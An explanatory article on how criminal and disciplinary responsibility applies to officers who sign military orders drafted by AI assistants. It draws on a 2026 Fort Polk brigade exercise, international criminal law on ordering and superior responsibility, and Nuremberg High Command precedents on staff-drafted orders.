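# Command responsibility for orders drafted by AI and signed by officers

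## How do AI assistants come to draft orders that officers sign?

Command responsibility is the general term for a military commander's accountability for what the forces under his or her command do. Much of it attaches to orders, and most headquarters issue their important orders in writing. Staff officers usually write the text, and the commander or a delegate signs it. By 2026, some US Army staffs were giving part of that writing to drafting assistants, which are AI systems that write orders, taskings or messages. These systems are usually built on large language models, programs that generate text using patterns learned from other text. An officer still signs the order. If it then causes unlawful harm, the blame may depend on which words a person wrote and which the machine wrote.

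### Commander, staff and order

A commander is the officer who holds legal authority over a unit. An army division of ten thousand soldiers or more contains brigades of a few thousand, and each brigade contains battalions of several hundred. A subordinate unit takes its orders from the unit above it, so a brigade commander receives orders from the division and gives orders to the battalions.

Commanders have staffs because one person cannot take in everything a decision needs. Intelligence changes by the hour, and units lose strength or run short of fuel. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, armies cope by giving each staff section part of the information to turn into advice. These sections include personnel, intelligence, operations and logistics. Staff officers prepare plans and orders for the commander but have no command authority over the units that receive them. A brigade's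 operations officer, for example, can move a battalion only in the commander's name.

Officers signed orders written by others long before AI assistants began drafting them. The War Department's *Staff Officers' Field Manual* (1940), for example, gave the staff the job of turning the commander's decision and plan into orders.

The main product of a headquarters is the operation order, a formal written document that sets out what subordinate units must do, when, where and under what limits. It has five paragraphs (situation, mission, execution, sustainment, and command and signal), with annexes for detail such as artillery fire or engineering work. NATO's *Formats for Orders* standardizes the layout for the allies that ratify it. Headquarters also issue shorter documents, such as warning orders, which give notice that a full order is coming, and taskings, which assign one job to one unit or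 office.

### From the division's order to the brigade's signature

Suppose a division orders one of its brigades to defend a ridge. The brigade's staff follows the U.S. Army's seven-step military decision-making process, which the Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) describes in order. In the first step, receipt of mission, the staff reads the division's order and sends the battalions a warning order so they can start preparing. In the second, mission analysis, it lists the tasks the division has stated (specified tasks) and the unstated tasks the brigade must also do (implied tasks). It also lists the limits on the brigade's freedom of action and what it knows about the enemy and the terrain.

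The staff next develops courses of action, each an outline of one way to hold the ridge. It tests them in a war game against the enemy's likely moves and compares them. The commander then approves one. The staff writes the full operation order only after that approval, at the seventh step.

Before the order goes out, the staff should check that its parts agree with each other and with the division's order. *7-41 Signature*, a Marine Corps University lesson on the final step in writing an order, lists signing before the staff has found and fixed the gaps as a common problem. After the commander signs, the headquarters sends the order to the battalions, and each battalion begins the same process for its own companies.

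Army staffs follow a one-third/two-thirds rule, under which a headquarters may use a third of the time before an operation for its own planning and must leave the rest to its subordinates. A brigade that overruns takes hours from the people who have to dig the positions. That alone makes anything that shortens the writing of orders attractive.

### Who signs, and what "for the commander" means

The U.S. Army's formats for orders are now in its field manual *Planning and Orders Production* (2022), which replaced several chapters and appendices of its *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014). By Army convention, the commander signs the original, and the headquarters keeps it on file. According to an older training text, *Annexes to Operation Orders*, an order ends with the signature, the list of annexes, the distribution, the classification, and, on every copy except the original,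 an authentication. The staff officer who authenticates the order attests, under the word "Official", that the document is genuine, but does not decide what the order contains.

The Army's own manuals show the same pattern on their opening pages, where authority, signature and authentication can belong to three different people. The 1940 manual went out by order of the Secretary of War, over the name of George C. Marshall as Chief of Staff, with a third name under "Official". The 2014 manual has the Secretary of the Army, the Chief of Staff, and an administrative assistant named Gerald B. O'Keefe in the same three places.

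When the commander is away or occupied, an authorised officer, often the chief of staff or the operations officer, may sign the original instead and add the words "for the commander". The order then takes its force from the commander's authority, not the signer's. Post-war courts had to decide how far such a signature made the signer liable. The Navy and Marine Corps use the phrase "by direction" in a similar way. The U.S. Navy's *Required Signatures on Permanent Change of Station (PCS) Orders* (2005) allows only the commanding officer, or a subordinate to whom that officer has specifically delegated the power in writing, to sign orders that move sailors to a new post. The commanding officer remains accountable after delegating. The Semper Admin Portal's *Naval Correspondence Messages*, a guide for Marine Corps clerks, says that the commander records the delegation on a form, the administrative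 chief checks its scope before routing anything to the delegate, and the unit keeps the form for ten years. Both rules cover personnel orders and correspondence rather than plans of attack, but the same idea applies. Here, the signing officer is the officer whose signature, or whose authority exercised by a delegate, puts an order into force.

A signature can also cover more paper than it touches. According to the Marine Corps University, the commander should review and sign the basic order but need not sign every annex or appendix. Details that decide who gets hurt, such as the timing of artillery fire, often sit in the annexes. (How much of it a signing officer can actually read in the time available is a separate problem, and AI affects it.)

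### The Fort Polk rotation

The most detailed public account of order-drafting with AI comes from the 3rd Brigade Combat Team of the 101st Airborne Division, which took its tools to the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana, in April 2026. Army brigades fight a long simulated battle there against a resident opposing force. Three captains on the brigade's staff, Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, described the exercise for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. They were writing about their own project (Lajeunesse was the brigade's innovation officer), which is a reason for caution about their praise and perhaps makes their list of errors more credible.

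Twelve hours into one planning cycle, the lead plans officer put on a headset and talked through a defence for twenty minutes, covering in sequence the terrain, routes, objectives, supporting positions and the branches the plan might take. The intelligence and fire support officers added details from their own fields, and a transcription tool recorded every word. Thirty minutes later, an AI tool trained on the structure of Army orders had turned the transcript into a first draft of a brigade operation order in the correct format.

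During the rotation, the staff produced three complete brigade orders, each in about twenty-three hours. The captains say this met the one-third rule, which would mean there were at least sixty-nine hours between the division's order and the operation. They also judge it much faster than most brigades manage at a training centre, but they do not compare it with a similar staff working without the tools.

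The talk at the map was one of five uses of AI. On receiving the mission, the staff fed the division's order into a tool that pulled out specified and implied tasks, constraints, command relationships and deadlines, and the brigade sent its warning order to the battalions within an hour. A second tool prepared material for mission analysis, so the operations officer brought a structured draft to the briefing instead of a folder of marked-up notes. After the scheme of manoeuvre was settled, AI drafted warning orders and order paragraphs, built timelines, and kept the documents consistent as the plan changed. In the last use, which produced no text for the order, the brigade's executive officer had a tool generate awkward questions (what happens to the fire plan if the main attack breaches half an hour early?) and put them to the staff.

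The staff reserved other functions for people. The plans officer developed courses of action by hand at the map with the commander and the operations officer. The staff also did not use AI to determine the commander's intent, choose the decisive operation, authorise fires, accept risk or sign orders. The captains say no regulation required this. They regard command responsibility as the reason the Army commissions officers, and they do not think an officer can hand it to a machine.

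Machine drafts, before any human edits, contained wrong unit designations and inverted phase lines, which are map lines that commanders use to coordinate movement. Some included control measures (named lines, points or areas that govern where units may move or fire) that had plausible names but did not exist in the original order. Calculations of how long a unit would need to cover a distance were off by thirty to sixty minutes. The captains think any one of these errors, in a published order, could have led to soldiers firing on their own side, a missed link-up or a breakdown in coordination at a critical moment. The same errors could also hurt civilians, since some control measures exist to keep fire away from them.

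Section chiefs caught these errors, and the captains credit training and discipline, because the chiefs refused to treat the output as already checked. But the captains don't say how many errors there were, in total or per draft, and their list leaves out any that everybody missed. The tools also ran in a connected, unclassified training environment that the captains call benign. They advise other brigades to settle three things before adopting any tool: a single authoritative version of each document, a process for controlling versions, and a validator for each class of product, meaning a named person assigned to check a machine draft before it goes to the signing officer.

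The brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, was less enthusiastic than his captains about using AI for planning when he spoke to reporters afterwards. Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* quotes him as saying that large language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space" and so do badly at developing courses of action. He thought AI might help to test courses of action that people had devised. He was, if anything, more enthusiastic than the captains about speed. He said the brigade produced its warning order in under half an hour, while they had written that it took less than an hour. He also said that the battalions were ready 72 hours early and used the extra time to rehearse and add obstacles.

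Bell and the captains agree that the machine should not devise the plan, but for different reasons. Bell bases his view on what current models do badly, so better models could overturn it. The captains hold that framing the fight and accepting its risks belong to the commander's office, an argument that doesn't depend on how capable the model is.

### Other staffs and the tools in service

In *1st Armored Division employs AI to sharpen combat edge*, an official Army news story, Moore (2026) quotes Lieutenant Colonel Crystal Hines, the chief logistics officer of the 1st Armored Division at Fort Bliss, Texas. Hines says her team saves roughly five days of preparation by generating first drafts of operation orders with AI. The figure is her estimate for her own section, and the story does not give the time the work took before. Mike Pierce, an operations officer in the same division, says that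 final products still need human refinement and that it is irresponsible for a staff to assume that everything an AI system generates is accurate enough. Neither officer says how much of the time saved goes back into corrections.

The tools have spread beyond enterprising units. *Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026), published in an Army professional bulletin, confirms that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general platform for generative AI, is online across the department. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the platform had 1.5 million users within six months. That number includes people who used it for any purpose, so it doesn't show how many orders are drafted there. According to a War on the Rocks commentary, the department added ChatGPT Mil to the platform in August 2026 for planning and logistics work that involves many documents. The commentary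 also describes Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026. Agent Network continuously monitors intelligence and operational systems and turns the results into options for a commander within seconds, while people still select the targets.

But uptake is patchy. In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026) draws on his own service as an action officer, one of the staff who take a tasking from first request to finished paper. He finds that the Pentagon's action officers still do essentially what their predecessors did in 1956.

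### Formatting what an officer said and supplying what nobody said

Drafting covers two different jobs, formatting and supplying content. An AI assistant formats when it puts what an officer has said or written into the required structure and wording. It supplies content when its draft contains a task, time, place, limit or assessment that no person gave it. A reader can tell the two apart by checking whether each instruction in the draft has a source in the transcript, the division's order or the staff's notes.

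Suppose the plans officer tells the room that the second battalion will hold the ridge until the scouts have come back through, and then fall back to the next line. If the AI writes this as a numbered task, with the battalion's full designation and the name of the line, it has formatted what he said. If it also writes that the battalion must be off the ridge by four in the morning, a time no one mentioned, it has added content. The plans officer did not decide on that deadline, though it may be sensible and may even be the one he would have chosen.

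The captains describe the tool's work on their talk at the map as formatting. They say it put "what we had actually said" into the Army's format, and the tactical idea stayed theirs. They also point out, fairly, that when people do this work by hand, somebody has to record, interpret and rewrite the commander's thought, and intent gets lost on the way. An accurate tool could bring the order closer to the commander's meaning than a tired captain would.

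But the captains' own list of errors shows how easily one job can turn into the other. An invented control measure is content the tool supplied when it was supposed to reproduce an existing order. The division's order by definition does not state implied tasks, so a tool that lists them is inferring what the brigade must do. A tool that works out how long a march will take is also drawing inferences. The captains class these as clerical jobs that need little judgment, which is roughly true of the effort involved, but a wrong implied task can send a company somewhere it should never have gone.

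Other systems supply content by design. At Nellis Air Force Base in 2025, an AI system built courses of action in under a minute, and 97 percent of its solutions were rated viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their solutions were rated viable. War on the Rocks, which reports the figures, cautions that the vendor had cleaned and arranged the data before the software received the problem, and that the trial lasted only two weeks. One operator called the output an "80 percent solution", and experienced planners still had to catch hidden assumptions and physical limits that made some options unworkable. The result weakens Bell's objection as a general claim about AI, though not as a claim about the language models he had.

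In an exercise at the Army's Command and General Staff College, AI did more of the staff's own analysis. Noll and McConnell describe a student group that had no intelligence officer and set up Claude, a commercial model from Anthropic, to act as the intelligence and operations staff of a corps. The students gave it forty scenario reports and had it judge which of five courses of action the enemy was following. It put the probability of an envelopment on one axis at 60 to 65 percent and that of an attack on another at 30 to 35 percent. The students gave more weight than the model did to the bridging equipment gathered on the second axis, and they kept the model's assessment going as a contrary view. Their next prototype makes Claude chief of staff over eight specialist agents and takes it through all seven planning steps, with one agent responsible for both the courses of action and the operation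 order. This is a classroom project using unclassified material, but in a headquarters organized this way, officers could first see the plan after it had been drafted.

When the assistant only formats what the plans officer said at the map, he can check the draft against his memory and the transcript. If the assistant supplies content itself, there is no earlier human statement to check it against, so the checker has to work out independently whether the time, place or task is right. Checking may be harder still for the signing officer, because he may not have been in the room when the plans officer spoke, and to him even a perfectly formatted draft is someone else's account of the plan.

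The Modern War Institute captains want the Army to set limits on AI drafting in unit procedures before units face the pressure of operations. They would prohibit AI from writing the commander's intent, the decisive operation or any product that needs a commander's approval "without explicit human validation". Read literally, this would let a machine write the commander's intent as long as a person validated it, which is not how the brigade worked at Fort Polk.

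## On what legal grounds can an officer be blamed for a signed order?

The captains at Fort Polk reserved the signature for a person because of command responsibility. Lawyers often use that phrase more narrowly, to mean a commander's liability for crimes by his troops that he failed to prevent or punish. This is more exactly called superior responsibility, and it applies to commanders who failed to act. An officer who signs an unlawful order has acted, so the usual charge is ordering, which means using authority to instruct someone to commit a crime. Officers whom no war crimes court would convict can still face lesser measures, from a court-martial for careless work down to a letter of reprimand.

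Civilian deaths do not by themselves make an order criminal. The law of armed conflict allows some harm to civilians near a military target and gives them no remedy for it, as the law professor Chris Jenks notes in the Lieber Institute's *The AI Ethics Principle of Responsibility and LOAC*. War crimes include aiming an attack at civilians, killing prisoners, and launching an attack knowing that the harm to civilians will clearly exceed the military gain.

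Suppose the brigade's order to defend the ridge tells the artillery to shell a school at dawn, and the only people in the school are families who have fled the fighting. Whether the signing officer is a criminal, a careless officer or neither depends mostly on what he knew when he signed.

### Ordering

Article 25(3)(b) of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, makes a person criminally responsible for ordering, soliciting or inducing a crime, but the statute does not define ordering. The ICTY (2004), the United Nations tribunal for the wars in the former Yugoslavia, defined ordering in the appeal of Dario Kordić and Mario Čerkez as a person in a position of authority instructing another person to commit an offence.

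The judges did not require any official chain of command between an accused and the perpetrators, so the authority need not be formal. Kordić was a former journalist who had become vice-president of the Bosnian Croats' self-declared state. The trial judges had sentenced him to 25 years, partly for his role in ordering the attack on Ahmići, where more than 100 Bosnian Muslim civilians died.

Older cases support the same conclusion. *The Nuremberg Military Tribunals and the Origins of International Criminal Law* (Heller, 2011) describes the High Command case, in which an American tribunal tried senior German officers after the main Nuremberg trial. General Reinecke argued that he could not have given orders to concentration camp staff because they were civilians outside his command. The tribunal rejected this argument because the staff had felt compelled to comply with his directives. By the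 same reasoning, an officer who signs "for the commander" can be guilty of ordering a crime, because the battalions treat the order as binding.

The Rome Statute also requires that the ordered crime occur or at least be attempted. The Nuremberg tribunals disagreed about this, as Heller shows with two generals who had both passed on the Commissar Order, Hitler's instruction to shoot captured Soviet political officers. One tribunal convicted Rendulic although there was no evidence that his troops had shot anyone, and treated the lack of evidence only as a reason to consider him less guilty. Another acquitted Reinhardt because the order had not been carried out. The Rome Statute's wording favours the Reinhardt tribunal's view. If a validator or a gunner stops the fire mission on the school before anyone takes a substantial step towards firing, nobody has ordered a crime in the sense of Article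 25, whatever the signing officer wanted.

If the guns fire, the prosecutor must link the order to the result. The UN tribunal for Rwanda held in 2015 that an order must have a "direct and substantial effect" on the illegal act (quoted in the Case Matrix Network's collection of rulings). This is rarely hard to show with a written fire mission.

The United States has not joined the Rome Statute, so an officer from the Fort Polk brigade would normally face a court-martial under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the American military's criminal code. Article 77 of the code has much the same effect. It treats as a principal anyone who commands an offence or causes an act that would be an offence if he had done it himself.

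### How much the signing officer must know

Article 30 of the Rome Statute sets intent and knowledge as the default mens rea, the state of mind that a crime requires. Article 25(3)(b), which covers ordering a crime, contains no exception to this default. A person intends conduct if he means to engage in it. He intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Knowledge means awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will follow in the same way. Because of the word "will", an officer who thinks only that civilians may be in the school does not meet this standard.

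The Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) worked under a different statute and settled on a lower threshold in the appeal of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general. His trial judges had held that a commander is guilty of ordering crimes if he knows there is a risk of them and accepts it. The appeal judges thought this test was much too broad, because any order to fight carries some risk of crimes and every commander who issued one would be guilty.

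To find a better line, they compared national laws. The US Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have drawn on, defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Australia's High Court held that someone who does not intend to kill or seriously injure is guilty of murder only if he knows that death or grievous harm is probable, not merely possible. German law can require only that the perpetrator sees the result as possible and not remote, and comes to terms with it for the sake of his goal.

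The judges adopted the test of "awareness of the substantial likelihood that a crime will be committed" in carrying out the order. They required an element of will as well as knowledge, and they treated anyone who gives an order with that awareness as having accepted the crime. The prosecutor therefore does not need to prove separately that the officer was content with the outcome. The judges put no percentage on "substantial". The ICTY repeated the test five months later in Kordić and Čerkez, where it made clear that direct intent is also sufficient.

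Applied to the school, the two standards come apart in the middle:

- If the officer knows that the building holds only families and signs anyway, he is guilty of ordering under either test.
- If he has read a report that families have probably moved in, and signs, he has the awareness that the Yugoslavia tribunal required, provided he understood how likely it was. Under Article 30 he has a real defence, because "probably" is not "will".
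- If the report was in his inbox and he never opened it, he fails to meet either test. Both depend on what he was actually aware of, and he was aware of nothing.

The ICTY's trial judges found that Blaškić had issued orders to the troops who went into the villages of Lončari and Očehnići, and that in doing so he intentionally took the risk that crimes would follow. The appeal judges noted that this seemed to stop short of finding that he had ordered the crimes, and they assessed it against the stricter standard.

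Under Article 32, a mistake excuses an officer only if it means that he lacked the required state of mind. If he honestly believes that the school is an enemy command post, he has made a mistake of fact, which excuses him if he therefore lacked the required knowledge. Believing that the law permits shelling a school full of families is a mistake of law and normally excuses nobody. The Nuremberg judges were more lenient about mistakes of law. According to Heller, the High Command tribunal would convict a field commander over an order only if it was criminal on its face or he knew it to be criminal, and it refused to punish errors of judgment on disputable legal questions.

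### When the soldier who obeys is innocent

Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, a soldier can use an order as a defence only if he was legally bound to obey it, did not know it was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. An order to kill prisoners is manifestly unlawful, meaning obviously illegal, so a soldier who carries it out cannot use this defence.

A fire mission, by contrast, gives a grid reference, a time and a type of ammunition. The battery commander cannot tell from the grid reference that the target is a school. If the text beside it reads "enemy command post", he has no reason to refuse. He also lacks the knowledge that the crime requires, so he may not have committed a crime, which would make it awkward to charge the signing officer with ordering one.

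Under Article 25(3)(a) of the Rome Statute, a person can commit a crime "through another person, regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible". If an officer signs an order to shell a school, knowing that families are inside, and lets the gunners believe otherwise, the law treats him as having shelled the families himself through the gunners. The AI drafting assistant cannot be the perpetrator or the "other person", because the International Criminal Court has jurisdiction only over natural persons.

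But Article 30 still applies to the officer behind the gunner. If he too believed the building was a command post, neither of them had a guilty mind, and no one committed a war crime, even though the families died. This is the correct reading of the statute, though people who first meet this result tend to assume they have misread it.

Prosecutors can charge a defendant on several grounds at once. The International Criminal Court charges against Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, a leader of the Janjaweed militia in Darfur, listed direct perpetration, co-perpetration, ordering, inducing, assisting and common purpose. In October 2025 the judges convicted him as a direct perpetrator, as a co-perpetrator and for ordering, according to REDRESS's *ICC holds first high-level Sudanese official responsible for international crimes in Darfur*. The grounds can cover different incidents or different aspects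 of the same one.

### Superior responsibility

Superior responsibility requires that the accused had effective control over the people who committed the crime, that he knew of the crime or had no legal excuse for not knowing, and that he failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it.

Effective control means a real ability to prevent or punish crimes, or at least to start proceedings against the perpetrators. The ICTY treated the indicators of effective control as a matter of evidence, not law. Rank alone may not establish it, and the lack of formal authority does not always rule it out. However, a staff officer who signs for someone else usually cannot be held responsible as a superior. Heller recounts that the judges in the High Command case held that a chief of staff could not answer for crimes by units under his general, because he had no command authority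 over those units. A staff officer can still be guilty of ordering a crime.

The law on what the superior must have known comes in three versions, and the differences are easy to miss:

- "Knew" means actual knowledge. Prosecutors can prove it from circumstances, and a commander's position counts as a sign of it, but the Blaškić judges did not treat position as sufficient proof.
- "Had reason to know" was the alternative in the Yugoslavia tribunal's statute. The superior must have had information available to him that would have put him on notice of his subordinates' crimes.
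- "Should have known" is the alternative for military commanders in Article 28(a) of the Rome Statute, judged by the circumstances at the time. Lawyers commonly read it as a negligence test.

The trial judges in Blaškić held that a commander who is ignorant because he neglected his duties "had reason to know" of the crimes. The appeal judges disagreed. They said that a commander who neglects to find things out has failed in a duty, but that superior responsibility does not punish that failure, and they warned that talk of negligence here leads to confusion. Suppose a brigade commander's gunners have been shelling schools. If he ignores a report about it on his desk, he had reason to know. If there is no report because he never required his batteries to send any, he is not liable under the Yugoslavia tribunal's test but could be under Article 28(a) of the Rome Statute. Civilian superiors face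 a more lenient standard under Article 28(b), which requires that they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, is closer to the "had reason to know" standard. Article 86(2) covers superiors who failed to take all feasible measures against a breach when they knew of it or had information that should have enabled them to conclude that it was happening or about to happen. Article 87 obliges states to require any commander who is aware of coming or past breaches to take steps to prevent such breaches and, where appropriate, to start disciplinary or criminal proceedings.

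Preventing and punishing are separate duties, because one concerns future crimes and the other past ones. A commander who allows a massacre cannot make up for it by holding a trial afterwards. He only has to take measures within his power, and in some circumstances reporting the crimes to the competent authorities is enough. The Blaškić judges did not accept that the prosecutor must always prove that the commander's failure caused the crimes. Article 28, however, covers crimes committed "as a result of" a failure to exercise proper control.

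For a signed order, superior responsibility matters mainly in two situations. The order may be lawful and the soldiers commit crimes while carrying it out. Or the officer may learn after the first salvo that his gunners are knowingly firing on families, and leave the order in force. In both, somebody under his control has committed a crime. If the gunners were honestly mistaken, there is no crime by subordinates for the superior to answer for, and the charge has nothing to attach to. (Proposals to treat the drafting assistant itself as a subordinate try to find a way round this.)

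The ICTY held that when the same facts support both ordering and command responsibility under the same count, judges should convict the person only of ordering. They should treat his senior position as an aggravating factor at sentencing.

Jenks observes that using AI does not change the test for commanders, which he sums up as reasonable foreseeability. He doubts that this is fair, because a commander may have little idea how an AI system will behave and had no part in setting its tolerance for risk. His examples are weapons. The concern is weaker for a written order, which the signing officer can at least read.

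### Dereliction, relief and reprimand

The officer who never opened the report about the school is not guilty of a war crime under either test for ordering, but he has done his job badly, and armies can discipline him for that.

Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice makes dereliction of duty an offence. The prosecution must prove that the officer had a duty, that he knew or reasonably should have known of it, and that he failed in it wilfully, through neglect or through culpable inefficiency. Neglect means failing to take the care that a reasonably prudent person would have taken in the same position. Culpable inefficiency is inefficiency without a reasonable or just excuse. Honest ineptitude is a defence. The Manual for Courts-Martial gives the example of a recruit who tries hard at rifle training and still fails to qualify.

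The prosecutor does not have to prove that anyone intended harm or that a subordinate committed a crime. The charge is simple if a regulation, an order or a unit's standing procedure required the officer to check the target list before signing. It is harder to prove if the duty is a vague expectation that officers read what they sign, because the defence can argue about how much reading that demanded. The maximum confinement is three months for neglect and six months for wilful dereliction. If the dereliction causes death or grievous bodily harm, the limits rise to eighteen months and two years respectively. A general court-martial can also dismiss an officer from the service.

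In British law, section 15 of the Armed Forces Act 2006 makes it an offence for anyone subject to service law to perform any duty negligently. The maximum sentence is two years' imprisonment, whether or not anyone is hurt.

Commanders can also act against an officer on their own authority, without going to court. A senior US Army commander can relieve a subordinate of command after losing confidence in him because of misconduct, poor judgment or inability to do the job. A general can issue a written reprimand and, after reading the officer's reply, decide whether to place the reprimand in a local file or the officer's permanent record. A reprimand in the permanent record often ends any hope of promotion. Neither measure requires proof beyond reasonable doubt or proof that the officer had a particular state of mind.

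The tests for ordering matter in practice. In October 2015 an American gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined sixteen service members, with penalties that included removal from command and letters of reprimand, but prosecuted none of them. Its investigators had found that the personnel involved did not know they were striking a hospital, and US Central Command held that the term "war crime" is typically reserved for intentional acts. Critics wanted a criminal investigation from outside the military, but the finding about knowledge would have made it very hard for any prosecutor to meet the tests for ordering.

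| Ground | Required act | Required state of mind | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering (Rome Statute, Article 25(3)(b)) | Using authority to instruct someone to commit a crime, which then occurs or reaches the stage of an attempt | Intent and knowledge, including awareness that the crime will follow in the ordinary course of events | Up to 30 years' imprisonment, or life in the gravest cases |
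| Ordering (Yugoslavia tribunal) | Instructing another person, from a position of authority, to do or omit something that leads to a crime | Direct intent, or awareness of a substantial likelihood of a crime | Imprisonment, up to life |
| Committing through another person (Rome Statute, Article 25(3)(a)) | Carrying out the crime by means of someone else, guilty or innocent | Intent and knowledge | Up to 30 years' imprisonment, or life in the gravest cases |
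| Superior responsibility (Rome Statute, Article 28(a), military commanders) | Failing to take all necessary and reasonable measures against crimes by forces under effective control | Knew or should have known | Up to 30 years' imprisonment, or life in the gravest cases |
| Superior responsibility (Yugoslavia tribunal) | Failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates under effective control | Knew or had reason to know | Imprisonment, up to life |
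| Dereliction of duty (US, Article 92) | Failing in a duty that the officer knew of or should have known of | Wilfulness, neglect or culpable inefficiency | Three months' to two years' confinement at most, depending on fault and harm; possible dismissal |
| Negligent performance of duty (UK, section 15) | Performing any duty negligently | Negligence | Up to two years' imprisonment |
| Relief from command (US Army) | Conduct that costs the officer a superior's confidence | None fixed | Loss of the post |
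| Reprimand (US Army) | Conduct that a superior judges to be below standard | None fixed | A letter on file, often the end of promotion |

### Where authorship comes in

None of the grounds in the table depends on who composed the order. The battery fires because the order carries the brigade commander's authority, whether a captain, a clerk or a drafting assistant typed the grid reference. Superior responsibility concerns what a commander did about his troops, and dereliction concerns how an officer carried out a duty. A staff officer who drafts a criminal order may also be liable, as some were at Nuremberg, but that does not relieve the officer who signed it of liability.

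Authorship matters as evidence, mainly of what the officer knew. Someone who wrote a sentence knows it is in the order, but an officer who signed forty pages that someone else drafted may not, especially if the sentence is in an annex.

Blaškić's trial judges considered the content of his written orders to one brigade, together with the scale and pattern of the attacks on Muslim villages around Kiseljak, and concluded that he must have known that extremely violent crimes would result. The appeal judges found fault with the legal standard in that passage, but inferring a commander's state of mind from his orders is ordinary. It depends on the commander having thought about the words. If an AI drafting assistant supplied them, the prosecutor needs other proof that the officer read and understood them.

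An officer's own changes to the AI draft could prove that he knew what the order said. If he moved the fire mission from six o'clock to five but left the adjacent line, which named the school, he would have trouble claiming that he never saw that line. If, according to the headquarters log, the order reached him four minutes before it went out and he changed nothing, he could hardly have read it. That would help him against a charge of ordering the attack, but it might be the most damaging evidence against him on a charge of dereliction.

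## How did courts divide blame when human staff officers drafted the orders?

Even before AI, several people could help write a single unlawful order. After the Second World War, American judges at Nuremberg tried German commanders alongside the staff officers who had written orders for them, and had to decide what each man had contributed. The fullest treatment of this question is in the US Military Tribunal Nuremberg's *High Command Trial* (1948), the judgment on thirteen senior officers. The judges convicted eleven of them of war crimes and crimes against humanity.

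The accused tended to blame one another. Commanders testified that they left some work to their chiefs of staff and did not always know what went out under their authority, while staff officers said that the commander alone answered for what they did in his name. The judges were sceptical of both claims. They applied Control Council Law No. 10, the Allied statute for these trials, which covered anyone who ordered or abetted a crime, took a consenting part in it, or was "connected with plans or enterprises" involving it. Because the last phrase, read literally, could cover even a typist, the judges required a personal, voluntary act by someone who knew that it was criminal under international law.

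### Issuing an order and passing one on

An order from Hitler or the army high command went through several headquarters before it reached a battalion. The US Military Tribunal at Nuremberg rejected as too broad the argument that a commander became responsible for a criminal order by transmitting it in any manner. A commander who puts a superior's order into his own chain of command adds his authority to it, and so helps to carry it out. But a headquarters may also just forward a document that a superior has addressed to someone else. The staff often does this without showing the commander, and the judges did not hold him responsible for it.

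The judges did not find Field Marshal Wilhelm von Leeb guilty on the charge concerning the Commissar Order, although units under him murdered many commissars. Leeb commanded Army Group North, with five to six hundred thousand soldiers, in the invasion of the Soviet Union. The army high command addressed the order to the armies under him, and his headquarters only forwarded it. He had protested repeatedly to the army's commander in chief and twice to Field Marshal Keitel, the head of the armed forces high command (the OKW). He also let his subordinate commanders know that he opposed the order.

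The judges did find von Leeb responsible over the Barbarossa Jurisdiction Order, which took offences by Soviet civilians away from the military courts and left them to the troops. Its wording on suspects was ambiguous at best, and seemed to let a junior officer have people shot on suspicion alone. The army group's war diary recorded that the order was sent to subordinate units, and the judges concluded that von Leeb had put it into the chain of command. He had disapproved of it, but only as a threat to discipline. He neither clarified the order nor instructed his units not to use it illegally, and units under him did so. "Having set this instrument in motion", the judges wrote, he had to take a measure of responsibility. He was sentenced to three years in prison, the lightest sentence in the case.

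The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The German High Command Trial* (1949), which reproduces long extracts from the judgment, gives the general rule for field commanders who passed on orders. The judges excused their errors on disputable legal questions, but held them responsible for passing on an order that "could, and from its terms would, be illegally applied" without adding proper safeguards. One paragraph of the order at issue left room for safeguards by allowing army group commanders to keep its provisions on civilians out of their areas, but none of them did so.

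A liaison officer who visited a tank group noted that prisoners were clearing mines from houses. The judges found the note too vague to prove that anyone had told von Leeb of this or that he had agreed to it, so they read it in his favour. But when von Leeb himself sent an unclear order to armed men, they held the ambiguity against him because they expected him to have made the order clear.

### What a signature "for" the commander settled

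In a German command, the chief of staff signed most orders, "for" the commander or "by order", and subordinates had to obey them. The commander himself signed letters to his superiors, and sometimes orders that set basic policy or that he wanted to stress.

Even if the commander had never seen an order issued in his name, the judges presumed that it represented his will "unless repudiated by him", since his staff would normally tell him about it. On this reasoning, a commander who learns of such an order and does not repudiate it has adopted it.

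The presumption settled whose authority lay behind an order, but not who was guilty. To convict, the judges still required knowledge and a personal connection, and they looked behind the signature for whoever had made the decision. On 5 September 1941, Otto Woehler, chief of staff of the 11th Army, signed an army order telling units to have civilians shot after interrogation if they were "sufficiently suspected" of espionage, sabotage or partisan activity. It made no exception for boys and girls. The US Military Tribunal Nuremberg regarded this as the kind of order a chief of staff would normally issue of his own accord, and considered the wording a matter for the chief of staff even if the commander had seen it. The tribunal held Woehler criminally responsible for the order.

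Woehler argued that the order did not mean what it appeared to mean. The judges disagreed, and added that if the text was wrong, he was the officer who should have had it corrected. They were more lenient about another order, on prisoners of war, which the army's senior quartermaster, Woehler's subordinate on the staff, had issued for the headquarters. Part of that order was criminal, but nothing in the document showed that Woehler was involved in it.

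### When drafting made a staff officer guilty

Troops cannot carry out a general's idea until someone turns it into a written order to particular units. The judges called staff officers "an indispensable link" in this process. They held that a staff officer commits a crime if he puts a criminal idea into the form of a military order, whether he writes it himself or has his subordinates write it, or if he personally makes sure that the order reaches the units that will act on it.

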